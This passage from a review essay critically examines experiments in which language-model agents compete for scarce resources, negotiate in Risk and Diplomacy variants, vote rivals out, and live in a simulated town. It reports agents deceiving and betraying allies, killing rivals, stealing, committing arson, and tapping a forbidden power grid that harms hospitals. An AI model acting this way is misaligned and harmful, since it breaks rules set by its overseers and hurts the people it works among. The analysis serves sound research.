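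The models' behavior doesn't fit well with Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that training on human text gives models something like a survival instinct. Such an instinct should make the same models fight for food and avoid poison, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and always went into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison and usually gave its energy away. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, which is evidence against the claim that larger models are more aggressive.

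Agents that gave up the treasure may not have been choosing survival over the task either, since an agent that expects to die on the way has no reason to set out, however much it values its own survival. When the path was safe, GPT-4o-mini kept to the task in half of its trials and every other model did so in all of them. With poison on the path, even the three models that always complied advanced only about 7 cells on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, as one would expect if the poison killed them before they arrived.

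The agents mostly cited need in their explanations. One reasoned that attacking "may be the only way to survive" and sent its target an apology. Another cited both its low energy and an earlier attack by the other agent, so need and self-defence were mixed.

### Raising the cost of living

Pasichnyk came closer to a proper test by increasing the food each agent had to eat every turn. Sixteen copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, lived on a 9-by-9 grid. Each turn, an agent could gather, move, attack, trade, rest or train one of its abilities. Pasichnyk reports that trade peaked when the food requirement was moderate, and compares this with the Yerkes-Dodson law, a century-old finding in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress.

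The table gives one run for each level of upkeep, with rates calculated from the published counts.

| Food needed per turn | Trades | Trades per 100 actions | Attacks | Attacks per 100 actions | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1.7 | 76 | 11.7 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.2 | 63 | 11.7 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 6.9 | 61 | 14.6 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 5.2 | 39 | 12.7 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 4.0 | 19 | 9.5 | 20 |

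The peak of 29 trades comes from a single run. A second run at the lowest upkeep gave 12 trades, close to the first run at that level, and Pasichnyk cites this as a sign of low variation. But two earlier validation runs with the same upkeep and number of food sites gave 37 trades and 4, and a third early run gave none. Those runs used an older version of the program, so they may not be strictly comparable, but one run at low upkeep produced more trade than the supposed optimum. Even if upkeep had no effect, the highest of five results would fall in one of the middle three positions 60 per cent of the time.

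The number of trades also falls on the right-hand side partly because the agents took fewer actions. At an upkeep of 7, the game lasted only 20 turns and the agents took 201 actions, against 648 at the lowest upkeep. Per action, they completed more than twice as many trades as agents at the lowest upkeep. These runs weakly suggest that agents trade more once food is short, for as long as they survive.

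Hunger hardly changed the share of actions that were attacks, which stayed between about 10 and 15 per cent. The number of attacks fell by three-quarters as upkeep rose, but so did the number of agents alive to make them. The rules may explain why the share changed so little. Pasichnyk writes that an attack uses up a token and damages the victim, but doesn't mention any loot. If there is none, a starving agent is no less hungry after attacking, although it may have removed a competitor.

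An earlier set of runs weakly suggests the opposite. Attacks rose from 6 to 16 to 22 as upkeep went from 0 to 1 to 2, with the number of food sites held constant. But each figure comes from one run, and the two validation runs at an upkeep of 2 had 58 and 10 attacks.

In a final run, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce. Half of them could propose to the other half, who could refuse. Nobody attacked anyone, compared with 76 and 85 attacks at the same upkeep in the main experiment. Agents may have spared each other because they were potential mates. But the grid was also smaller, the game shorter and the list of actions longer, and there was only one run. The abstract describes this as a softer kind of pressure under which all agents survive, but 7 of the 19 agents died.

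### When thinking uses up energy

In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, each word an agent generates uses up some of its energy, so a model that deliberates too long can starve. Five small open models answered exam questions over 30 rounds. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, used one and a half times as much energy per word as the 4-billion-parameter models, but over three times as much per round. The published formula for energy use implies that it wrote roughly 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a round, compared with about 4,200 for one of the smaller models. The 9-billion-parameter model ran out of energy after five rounds on average.

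Whether the agents helped each other depended on their instructions. When each agent was told to maximise its own energy, none donated. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, one small model, Gemma4-E4B, used 29 per cent of its actions to donate, and almost all donations went to the two largest models. Gemma4-E4B then ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

These sacrifices achieved little. The agents stayed active for a combined total of 109 out of a possible 150 rounds under the selfish goal and 112 under the shared one. Hansen and colleagues also report that every agent spent more than it earned under the shared goal. Their measure seems to count gifts as spending but not as income, which would overstate how much the group lost through giving.

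In this world, agents donated only when energy was scarce and the prompt had asked them to care about the group. When Hansen and colleagues no longer deducted extra energy for larger models, every agent used less energy, none ran out, and donations stopped even under the shared goal.

The Energy Society does not show that agents stay peaceful when they are short of energy. Hansen and colleagues created scarcity by cutting the number of jobs from twelve to six, but that still left enough for the five agents. Under the selfish goal, the three small models stayed active throughout, as before. In a separate version with all twelve jobs available, an agent could spend 10 energy to make one job worthless. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all and only under the selfish goal. Sabotage took up the agent's turn and brought it nothing, so agents had little reason to do it.

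Agents did find an easier way to get ahead, through the advice they gave one another. Before each round, every agent recommended an action for each of the others. Under the selfish goal, agents more often recommended the same job to several rivals while avoiding it themselves. Rivals who followed that advice would have had to split the reward.

### Changing the agents' values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, kept the supply of resources constant and changed the agents' values. In their world, CIVA, 25 GPT-4o agents work in three factories. Each agent starts with about 8 units and uses about 1 a day. Agents can also explore, give, attack, create new residents, or propose merging two factories.

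Under the published formulas, if the three factories are equal and the workers spread out evenly, each agent earns about 0.67 units a day, a third less than it needs. If all three factories merged into one, 25 workers would each earn almost exactly the 1 unit a day they need. Earnings per worker fall with every worker added, so when one dies, its colleagues earn more.

Attacking is so profitable on paper that an agent that simply followed the incentives would do it constantly. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of success against an equally rich agent and an 88 per cent chance against one with 2 units less. A successful attacker kills the victim and takes everything it has, while a failed attack has no effect. At the start, a successful attack on an equal would bring in about twelve days' wages, without the attacker having to miss a day's work.

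Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label acts of cooperation and betrayal in the logs of GPT-4o agents in CIVA. Without any value prompt, about nine in ten of these acts were cooperative. The rules of CIVA cannot explain this restraint, so it probably came from the model or from a prompt that describes neighbours in a town.

The cooperative share fell to about seven in ten as more agents were prompted to value power and dominance. In one log, an agent invited a neighbour to join a "guaranteed attack" on a third agent, then attacked the neighbour instead. When all agents were prompted to be indifferent to the needs of others, the population quickly collapsed.

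Zhang and colleagues put the value in a section of their template headed "Role" and tell the agent, in capital letters, not to act out of character. An agent that attacks after reading that strength defines survival is therefore playing its assigned role, although they present these as effects of values without role-play.

Some effects of the prompts did not follow directly from the instructions. Agents told to reject tradition kept the population higher, apparently because they were more willing to accept newcomers and merge factories, and the arithmetic above shows how much a merger is worth. Agents told to reject power gave each other gifts and guarded so carefully against hierarchy that they hardly expanded, and the population became more likely to collapse.

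### Taking from people outside the group

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) lets agents survive by harming people who cannot retaliate. Four copies of one model must survive 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a grid that supplies 10 units at once. The prompt warns that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that using it directly harms people, and that doing so is forbidden.

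At the lowest of the three supply levels, all four agents survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. At the other two, they start with enough power to last the whole run, so they don't need the grid to survive.

In 570 runs with 11 models, scarcity substantially increased use of the grid by nearly half of the models. Others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used it, even when they were about to run out of power. A third group, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used it heavily at every level of scarcity, and some of these models used it even more when power was scarce. The highest count was 36 taps in one run with abundant power, which would supply 360 units to four agents that need 52 between them.

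The agents almost never cooperated. Those that obeyed the prohibition survived only half the time, although a fair division of the battery would have saved them all. Mohammadi and Yavari then gave each agent a guilt score that rose whenever it used the grid, and described the score to the agent in words once it was high. Use of the grid fell by up to 54 per cent. They also report that cooperation rose by more than 1,000 per cent, though from a level close to zero.

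Claude 3.5 Haiku was tested in both laboratories' worlds, which is rare. It shared its last energy in Masumori and Ikegami's test and left the hospital grid alone in this one, which suggests a stable tendency in the model.

### Does scarcity raise violence?

The experiments disagree mainly because their rules reward aggression so differently.

| World | How supply changed | What aggression brings | Aggression when supply fell |
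|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Leviathan | It did not | Food or land, and status | Not tested |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Food removed, and the group cut to two | All of the victim's energy | Apparently higher for some models |
| Survival Arena (Pasichnyk) | Higher upkeep | No loot described | Roughly the same per action |
| Energy Society | Fewer jobs | Nothing | Not tested |
| CIVA | It did not | All of the victim's holdings | Not tested |
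| Mohammadi and Yavari | Less power | 10 units from the grid | Higher in nearly half of the models |

Scarcity seems to make some models more aggressive, but only when aggression gets them food immediately. The best evidence is in the last row, which draws on hundreds of runs at three levels of supply, though it concerns theft from outsiders. The evidence that hunger makes language-model agents attack one another is weaker.

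GPT-4o appears in two of these worlds and behaved very differently in them. It killed its neighbour in most trials when there was no food, but seldom betrayed anyone in CIVA, where killing was just as rewarding. In CIVA, wages made the initial 8 units last about 24 days, and neighbours sent gifts. In the test without food, an agent had 20 steps left and could gain nothing from the other agent except its energy. GPT-4o probably behaved differently because a living neighbour was useful only in CIVA, although the stories in the two prompts are also very different.

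Need is therefore the best-supported of the three steps, but it cannot explain everything. Models that tapped the grid 36 times needed nothing, and GPT-3.5 robbed its neighbours when farming would have produced five times the food it needed. Agents in Bhandary and colleagues' world attacked more when they could see their neighbours' holdings, which suggests that opportunity matters too.

Fear remains almost untested as a motive for attack. Where any neighbour can kill without warning, an agent may attack in self-defence, and none of these experiments separates this motive from others. Masumori and Ikegami could do so by telling one of the two starving agents that the other cannot attack. If the agent killed anyway, fear could not be the reason.

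There is even less evidence for imitation. The robbers in *Artificial Leviathan* repeated their own successes, as instructed, but there is no clear evidence that they copied other agents' successes. A direct test would show other agents' attacks to some agents and hide them from the rest. Moroni and colleagues' inherited marker had only a tiny effect, which shows that agents do not automatically take up every suggestion to be violent.

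These worlds also provide little evidence about whether hungry agents would unite against a strong one, because in most of them allies are no more effective than a lone attacker. In CIVA, agents invite each other to joint attacks, but the formula counts only the attacker's own wealth, so an ally adds nothing. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, any agent can kill any other, according to the prompt, so even the richest agent is exposed and an attacker needs no help. Several agents could wear down the same opponent only in Survival Arena, but Pasichnyk's published counts do not show who attacked whom.

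## Conquest games with private negotiation

Allies matter far more in conquest games than in most survival worlds, because territory is limited and players can help one another take it. Players negotiate in private, and nothing enforces the promises they make. If language-model agents balance power at all, they should do it in these games, by putting aside their quarrels to stop whoever is about to win.

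### Four players and two possible goals

O'Neill and colleagues built a simplified version of Risk with twelve territories. Ten of them form four regions, one in each corner of the map, and the other two are chokepoints on the routes between opposite corners. Each player has two secret goal regions, always in diagonally opposite corners. Only two such pairs exist, so at least two of the four players must have the same goals. Any two players have either the same goal regions or entirely different ones, and they can find out which only from each other's moves and messages.

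Each turn, a player receives 2 troops, plus 2 for every region it fully controls. It may start one private conversation of up to eight messages. It also gets up to 2 support troops, which it can place only on opponents' territory and loses if it does not use them. Two players who send each other the full allowance therefore each get 4 troops a turn instead of 2. But the recipient keeps the troops and only one player can win, so helping a partner strengthens a future opponent. In the theory covered earlier, weaker partners refuse some alliances for this reason.

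In one game that O'Neill and colleagues describe, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow in mid-game, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance to collect more support troops, and won on turn 17 by betraying Blue.

### What negotiation was worth

O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games with six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.2 and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. For their baseline, which they call the reference agents, they assigned these models to seats at random. In the main experiment, they changed one player's instructions or powers and kept its three rivals unchanged, using the same 162 starting positions each time. The table gives win counts calculated from the published rates.

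| Change to one player | Wins in 162 games | Win rate | Negotiations in which it deceived | Promises it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Barred from negotiating | 20 | 12.3% | – | – |
| Told to keep to one partner | 27 | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| Told to bargain harder | 50 | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Told to seek support troops | 50 | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 53 | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

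The player barred from talking won little more than half as often. It may have won less often because it had no allies, or because its three rivals, who could talk, agreed to attack it. Counting the attacks on the silent player would distinguish the two explanations. The second would be evidence that agents gang up on an isolated player, which is different from balancing against a strong one.

The prompt to deceive produced the most wins, showing, as O'Neill and colleagues conclude, that a more deceitful strategy can beat other language models. But the deception itself may not have been what helped. The player told to seek support troops won only three fewer games, and it deceived its partners hardly more than the baseline player did. All three successful prompts pushed the agent to pursue its own advantage in negotiations, which may be why they worked. The gains would be limited if all four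 players followed the same advice, because each game has at most one winner and their average win rate could not exceed 25 per cent.

None of these differences is statistically significant under the strictest common correction for five comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.01. The smallest p-value, for the ban on negotiating, is 0.013. Without the correction, every change except the single-partner rule passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

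### How people bargained with the models

Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three models. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the human's seat.

| | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
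| Promises of support troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | Unknown | 20.2% | 31.2% |

One passage of the paper gives the human deal rate as 83.5 per cent, but the introduction and the detailed results both have 73.5.

People and models differed most clearly in how they exchanged support troops. People received more than five promises of troops for each promise they gave, while the models gave more promises than they received. A cautious player in a game with one winner would behave as the people did. The models' behaviour could come from training that rewards helpfulness, or from a prompt that presents support as a normal part of every turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as the humans despite its generosity, so giving support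 may reduce a player's chance of winning less than the theory suggests.

People were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro. O'Neill and colleagues say the same of the models in general, but the gap between humans and the reference agents, 65.4 against 70.2 per cent, could easily be chance.

Gemini deceived in more of its negotiations than the reference agents did, but it also kept more of its promises. A program checked whether players did what they had agreed to, while GPT-5.2 read the agent's private reasoning and judged whether it had lied, misled its partner or hidden its intentions in bad faith. An agent that kept a non-aggression pact could still be judged deceptive for concealing that it needed its partner's land. The human players recorded no private reasoning, so it is unknown whether they deceived more or less often.

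A third measure should reveal betrayal but does so poorly. It compares how often a player attacks each rival with how often it opens talks with that rival, and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no overlap. The reference agents scored 0.93 and the humans 0.85. O'Neill and colleagues infer from this that people shift more readily between friendship and attack. But players can attack many times a turn and can open talks only once, so the score can be high even when the targets are the same. A player that made ten attacks and opened talks twice, all with the same rival, would score 0.8.

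A second comparison is with how people negotiate in Diplomacy, an older conquest game. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising, in about 4,000 games between people. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more territory that game year, and discussing moves had the strongest link. The correlations are weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. Use of every tactic was also closely correlated with how much a player wrote, so the link with territory may arise because players in a strong position have more to talk about.

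Li and colleagues then asked three small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to write the next message in 1,000 of these human negotiations. The models' mix of tactics differed from people's, especially in sharing personal thoughts and reassuring a partner. Training the models on 18,420 messages from players who later gained territory brought the mix closer to people's. But the models never played a game, so the study cannot show whether a more human style would win them allies or make them keep their word.

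### Diplomacy with ordinary language models

In Diplomacy, seven players act as the European powers of the early twentieth century. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which lets its owner maintain one army or fleet. Players talk in private, then all submit their orders at once. Every unit has the same strength, so an attack on a defended province succeeds only if other units support it, and a player may support another player's attack. The first to hold 18 centres, just over half, wins, so the game ends at about the point where one player becomes dominant.

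Diplomacy was a test for AI long before chatbots could play it. In 2022, Meta's Cicero reached human level by combining a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with separate planning algorithms, after training on human games. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed its success mostly to strategy and much less to conversational skill. Another Meta system, Diplodocus, played the version without communication. An expert interviewed for *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recalled that it moved into a neighbour's home centre early in one game and still finished in an extremely strong position. Experienced players would often read such a move as an act of war.

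*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) made the full game playable by models with no special training. The model under test always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other powers. Each model played 20 games, which ended by the game year 1925. This format makes scores comparable, though six copies of one model may all attack France without agreeing to. *DipLLM* (2025) also pits one agent against six copies of another, but its agents don't negotiate.

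A model's score is the number of years it survives, plus its supply centres at the end, plus a bonus for winning early. The published scores make sense if years count from 1900, so that a power surviving to 1925 gets 25 points before any centres are added. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, close to what a survivor with 16 centres would get, and Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4, close to what a survivor with about 4 would get. The score therefore rewards survival heavily, but the agents' instructions were to take 18 centres and that no other result was acceptable.

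The prompts strongly affected play. Mistral-Small at first ordered 58.9 per cent of its units to hold, or stay where they were. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times. In the last version, they told the model that holding meant a win rate of zero and called its units conquistadors. Holding fell to 24.1 per cent. With this version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, compared with three of ten before. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

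The original passivity does not show that the models preferred peace, because a model that doesn't know how to use its army can look much like one that chooses restraint. The standard prompt already told each power to expand aggressively and avoid holding. Weaker models held the most, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that they had seen little Diplomacy strategy in training.

They also report that o3 did better without talk, and suggest that good relations had made it reluctant to take its allies' land. But they measured o3's lead over another model, Kimi-K2, which was 0.65 points with talk and 3.1 without, so Kimi-K2 may have got worse instead. The published p-values also imply an uncertainty of about 2.8 points in the 2.45-point difference between those leads, so talk may have made no difference to either model.

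### Whether resentment became resistance

After each round of talks, each agent rated every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Duffy and colleagues write that attitudes towards a player typically worsen as its army grows. On its own, this pattern looks like the start of a balancing coalition.

According to the captions on their charts, however, a model's ratings of the others fell steeply as it gained supply centres, except in the case of Claude Opus 4, while the others' opinions of it stayed more neutral. If the captions are right, the strong power grew hostile and its potential victims did not react much, which is closer to a failure to balance. Even if the others had clearly soured on the largest power, that would not necessarily be a sign of balancing, because powers grow by taking centres from their neighbours, and a neighbour that has just lost one has reason to resent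 the attacker whatever its size.

Joint action against a leader would be visible in this game's orders, because one power would order its units to support another's attack on the leader. Duffy and colleagues logged every order but do not report how often powers did this. Their figures on promises suggest that such an attack would often have failed. Two copies of GPT-4o identified promises made by four models over eight games each and judged whether the next orders kept them.

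| What the agent promised | Share broken, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 19–49% |
| To support another power | 66–76% |
| To attack together | 60–78% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, because the models kept promises that demanded little of them and broke those that limited their freedom. Inactivity explains the pattern just as well, since an agent that leaves its armies where they are keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to join an attack. Many of the smaller models left more than half of their units in place. The order prompt also listed how an agent's own units could support one another but left the agent to work out how to support a foreign army, so some apparent betrayals were probably mistakes. Whatever the reason, agents most often failed to provide the kinds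 of help that a coalition against a leader needs.

In two of the games that Duffy and colleagues describe, the weaker side gave in to the stronger or helped it. Playing as France, Kimi-K2 threatened Italy, got everything it had demanded, and invaded anyway. Playing as Turkey against o3 as Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself. When Russia was about to eliminate it, Turkey agreed to disband its last unit and passed on intelligence about Italy. Political scientists call siding with the stronger power bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of the model it faces, but its behavior could also reflect its position, which was strong in one game and weak in the other.

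Messages can also weaken a hostile coalition. In another experiment, a small Turkey had one round of talks to win over the six other powers, all played by Mistral-Small and all initially its enemies. Lies moved a power away from "enemy" in 11 per cent of cases, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey did so in 31 per cent. The experiment recorded ratings, not orders, so it is unclear whether any of the powers would have called off an attack. The result still matters for balancing, because a leader could use the same trick to break up a coalition against it.

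Every, the company that launched the project, reported that in the early games o3 schemed and manipulated while Claude often chose peace over victory. Such anecdotes may well include real cases of players uniting against a leader, but they aren't evidence that agents tend to balance against a leader without a count of the times when players could have united and did not.

### Voting out the strongest

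Elimination games make balancing easier, since every player has one vote and needs no army. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models talk in pairs, make speeches and vote out one player in each of five rounds. The eliminated players choose the winner from the two finalists, so an agent that betrays its allies may need their votes later, which is not the case in O'Neill and colleagues' game.

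GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, where an average player would win one in seven. It could hardly have won so often if the other players had recognised it as the strongest and voted together. The players were anonymous and their holdings were hidden, so they could judge a rival's strength only by what it said. Murphy's results therefore support the claim that a persuasive agent can avoid becoming a target more strongly than the claim that agents don't care who is ahead.

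In the final votes, models from a finalist's own developer were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than other models were. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's finalists, at 15.7 points, and not detectable for Anthropic's. Names were hidden, so the most likely reason is that related models find each other's arguments or style more convincing. In a mixed population, this could lead models to form coalitions with others from the same developer even when balancing power would require different ones.

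Agents that know each other's model families can use those labels to choose targets. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* includes one exchange from a 2026 experiment in which twelve agents vote one another out. A GPT model that had been told it was a Gemma proposed removing a GPT agent, to cut that faction from three members to two while the others stayed at three. By its own count, the target's faction was no larger than the others, so the proposal reflected rivalry between groups rather than resistance to the strongest group.

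The length of a game can change which model wins most often. *So Long Sucker*, a post from January 2026, describes 162 plays of a four-player game that John Nash and three colleagues designed so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. The open model GPT-OSS won 67 per cent of games lasting about 17 turns but 10 per cent of those lasting about 54, while Gemini 3 Flash's win rate rose from 9 per cent to 90 per cent. Gemini's 90 per cent win rate suggests that its three opponents did not combine against it effectively, though they may have tried.

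Civilization, a much longer game of expansion, may offer the best data for counting attacks on the leader. For their benchmark CivBench, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 307 multiplayer games of Civilization V with seven models and trained separate models to estimate each player's chance of winning at every turn. A researcher could use these estimates to identify the leader throughout the game and check whether attacks shift towards a player as its chances rise, after allowing for how many neighbours it has.

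### Stable groups that face no enemy

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, report that language models formed stable coalitions in 73.2 per cent of runs of a team-formation game. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, sort themselves into teams to answer questions. A team's value is based on its members' best score in each of three skills, with a deduction that grows with the size of the team, and the members share it equally. Unlike in a conquest game, agents cannot attack or take anything, and an agent's payoff does not depend on how agents outside its team group themselves.

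That last assumption removes the balance of power. In a conquest game, the value of an alliance depends on who opposes it, and a third party can ruin that value by joining the other side. Guo and colleagues' measure of stability also covers only agents that switch teams alone, not two agents that leave together, which is how a coalition would usually break up in Diplomacy.

Guo and colleagues tested for stability by asking each agent whether it would prefer another team. By their published formula and skill scores, an agent working alone earns between 0.51 and 0.57, while a member of even the best pair earns only 0.19, and members of larger teams earn less. Every agent should therefore leave its team, and the only equilibrium has no coalitions. Yet in one of their examples of a stable run, an agent joins a team of two. The 73.2 per cent seems to measure how often the models settled into teams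 they said they were content with, rather than how often they reached an equilibrium in the payoffs.

Guo and colleagues show that the prompt affects how often agents reach a stable grouping. Runs were stable 41.8 per cent of the time when agents were asked directly, 58.4 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 73.2 per cent when the prompt listed specific points to consider, such as complementary skills and the cost of coordination. They also prove that a stable grouping exists, but only if agents can reliably detect differences in value smaller than about 0.04. By their own estimates, the models made errors on differences of 0.14 to 0.22. For agents with errors this large, they offer a lower bound of 35 per cent on stability, which depends partly on a quantity they estimated from the same experiments.

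### Has balancing been shown?

These experiments show that language-model agents form alliances, profit from them and betray them. Whether agents also balance against the leader is not established, because neither O'Neill and colleagues nor Duffy and colleagues report whether players turn on whoever is closest to winning more often than that player's location and wealth would explain.

O'Neill and colleagues' rules would make balancing hard to find. Players see only the territories they hold or border, and they don't know which regions their rivals need. Two regions together contain about five of the twelve territories, so a player can be one move from victory without being the largest. Agents that failed to stop such a player might have been willing to balance but unable to tell whom to stop. Showing every player the full map and all four goals would test this.

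Duffy and colleagues' program can replay one phase of a saved Diplomacy game dozens of times, at about one-eightieth of the cost of full games. A researcher could use it to test whether models balance against a strong power. One power would start with 16 centres, and the models would negotiate and give orders. The phase would then be repeated with that power cut to 8 centres and the other 8 shared among its rivals. If the rivals balance, they should support one another's attacks on that power more often when it has 16 centres. The test should use several different models, because the copies of small 2025 models that filled most seats in the original experiments often struggled to give valid orders.

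Even clear balancing in these games would not show that agents can share power for long. When only one player can win and only victory counts, a lasting peace is worth nothing to anyone. If three equally strong players agreed never to fight again, each would get zero, so each should prefer a war that it has a 5 per cent chance of winning. In Polborn and Polborn's model, by contrast, peace gives each player its share of the prize, so three equal players would each give up a third of it by going to war. Agents in a single-winner game still have reason to stop a leader, because its victory ends their chances. But any peace lasts only until someone tries to win, and a game played to its natural end always has a single winner.

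Changing the payoffs would remove this limit. Diplomacy's usual rules let the survivors agree to a draw, as Li and colleagues note, and a prompt could assign some value to a draw. *Welfare Diplomacy*, a 2023 variant by Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, has no single winner. Players earn points for supply centres that they do not use to maintain armies, so all of them can do well by disarming. Language models achieved high joint scores under these rules, but a player that kept its army could exploit them.

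## Worlds that run for days with mixed models

*Emergence World* has no way to win, unlike conquest games. Its agents live together in a simulated town for about two weeks. Deepak Akkil and colleagues built it at Emergence AI, a company that makes autonomous agents for businesses, according to the news site Verdict. They ran five copies of the town with ten agents in each. Four copies each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every copy had the same roles, rules and starting resources.

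An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents recharge by spending compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with 3 credits and earns more by pitching its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for gifts, or steal up to 10 credits from anyone nearby. The prompts describe theft, violence and arson as crimes, but the program allows them. (*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which the next section covers, studies a similar town with enforced rules.) A proposal that wins 70 per cent approval takes effect and can, for example, change the constitution, move credits or permanently remove an agent.

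The crime totals below come from the company's blog post on *Emergence World* and cover completed punches, thefts and arson. The Gini coefficients cover only the surviving agents' credits.

| World | Crimes | Alive at the end | Gini coefficient | Credits given away per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | – | – |
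| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | – | – |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 0.59 | 4.44 |

Each row is one run. Akkil and colleagues ran every version several times and report that the broad outcome was consistent, but they don't say how many times they ran each version or how much the results varied.

The prompts encourage conflict. Every agent has a need for influence, which it can meet by writing good blog posts or by asserting "social dominance" through punches and threats. The Conflict Mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the Resource Strategist's instructions include destabilising rivals. These runs therefore can't show whether models would start fights unprompted. But all five worlds had the same prompts, so if the runs are typical, the gap between Claude's 0 crimes and Gemini's 683 comes from the models.

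### What killed the agents

Agents in this town die only when their energy runs out or when the others vote to remove them, so punches did not kill Grok's agents. Grok's and Gemini's worlds had almost the same number of crimes per day, about 46, yet all of Gemini's agents survived.

Crime could still have contributed to the deaths. A thief can take the credits its victim needs to recharge, and a fire can keep an agent out of its home, the only place it can recharge. Neglect could also explain the deaths, since Grok's agents ran on a version of the model that does not reason before it acts. The paper does not break them down by cause.

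GPT-5-mini's agents committed two crimes and died because they did not do what they needed to survive. Their deaths may reflect poor cooperation as well as poor self-care, but they are not evidence of conflict. Agents get credits mainly from other agents' votes, so a group in which nobody pitches or votes will starve. Researchers could use the logs to tell these causes of death apart. An agent that died with unspent credits neglected itself, and one that died soon after a robbery may have been a victim of conflict.

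The company also claims that agent societies reach tipping points and then collapse suddenly. The blog alphai.cz (2026) reads the company's graph of Grok's crimes as two quiet days followed by a surge. For the paper's second measure, a language model labelled every logged action, including attempts and mere mentions of crimes. It flagged 51 actions in Grok's world on the first date, then 93, 100, 71 and 84, which looks like steady trouble from the start. Even a sudden die-off would not need a tipping point, because agents that start with equal energy and credits may well run out at about the same time.

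### Wealth and votes

The wealth figures imply that one agent in the mixed world held more than half of all credits. That world's Gini coefficient of 0.59 covers only three survivors. With so few agents, a coefficient that high means that the richest held about 90 per cent of the credits, or at least 59 per cent if the researchers used the version of the formula that corrects for small groups. In the Claude world, where the coefficient was 0.48 among ten agents, the richest could have held anything from about a fifth to 58 per cent.

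Credits don't make an agent stronger, however. A rich agent can be robbed as easily as a poor one, so wealth in this town is not dominance in the theory's sense. Votes are closer to real power. The constitution requires approval from 70 per cent of all agents, so seven of ten can remove any of the other three. If only living agents count, three out of four can still remove the fourth, but two out of three make up only 67 per cent. The mixed world's three survivors were therefore safe as long as each voted against its own removal. They spent days preparing to welcome a fourth agent, whose arrival would have let three agents expel one again, but it never appeared.

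The company's post on *Emergence World* describes one removal, in which an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote against itself after relationships and governance broke down. This almost certainly happened in the mixed world, since no agent died in the Claude or Gemini worlds and the other two worlds ended within a week. In the mixed world, Mira and another agent, Flora, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents. The removal is the closest any of these worlds came to a group acting against its most dangerous member, though it depended on Mira's own vote.

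The relationship measure counts rivals, so a dense network of relationships does not show that agents formed coalitions. Gemini's agents declared 43 of the 90 possible relationships, the most of any world, but they also committed the most crimes, and many of those relationships may have been rivalries. The logs record who attacked whom, so a researcher could check whether agents robbed the richest more often than chance would predict.

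### Whether the worlds reached distinct end states

Akkil and colleagues claim that the five worlds converged on distinct "attractor states". They assigned the labels themselves, using a rubric that defines collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating. By that definition, the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds all collapsed. But the researchers labelled the GPT-5-mini world dysfunctional, which in the rubric applies only to intact populations, and the mixed world complex. The other two populations survived but behaved very differently from each other.

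"Attractor" is also too strong a word. It normally means a state that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. These worlds all started the same way, and the researchers introduced no disturbances.

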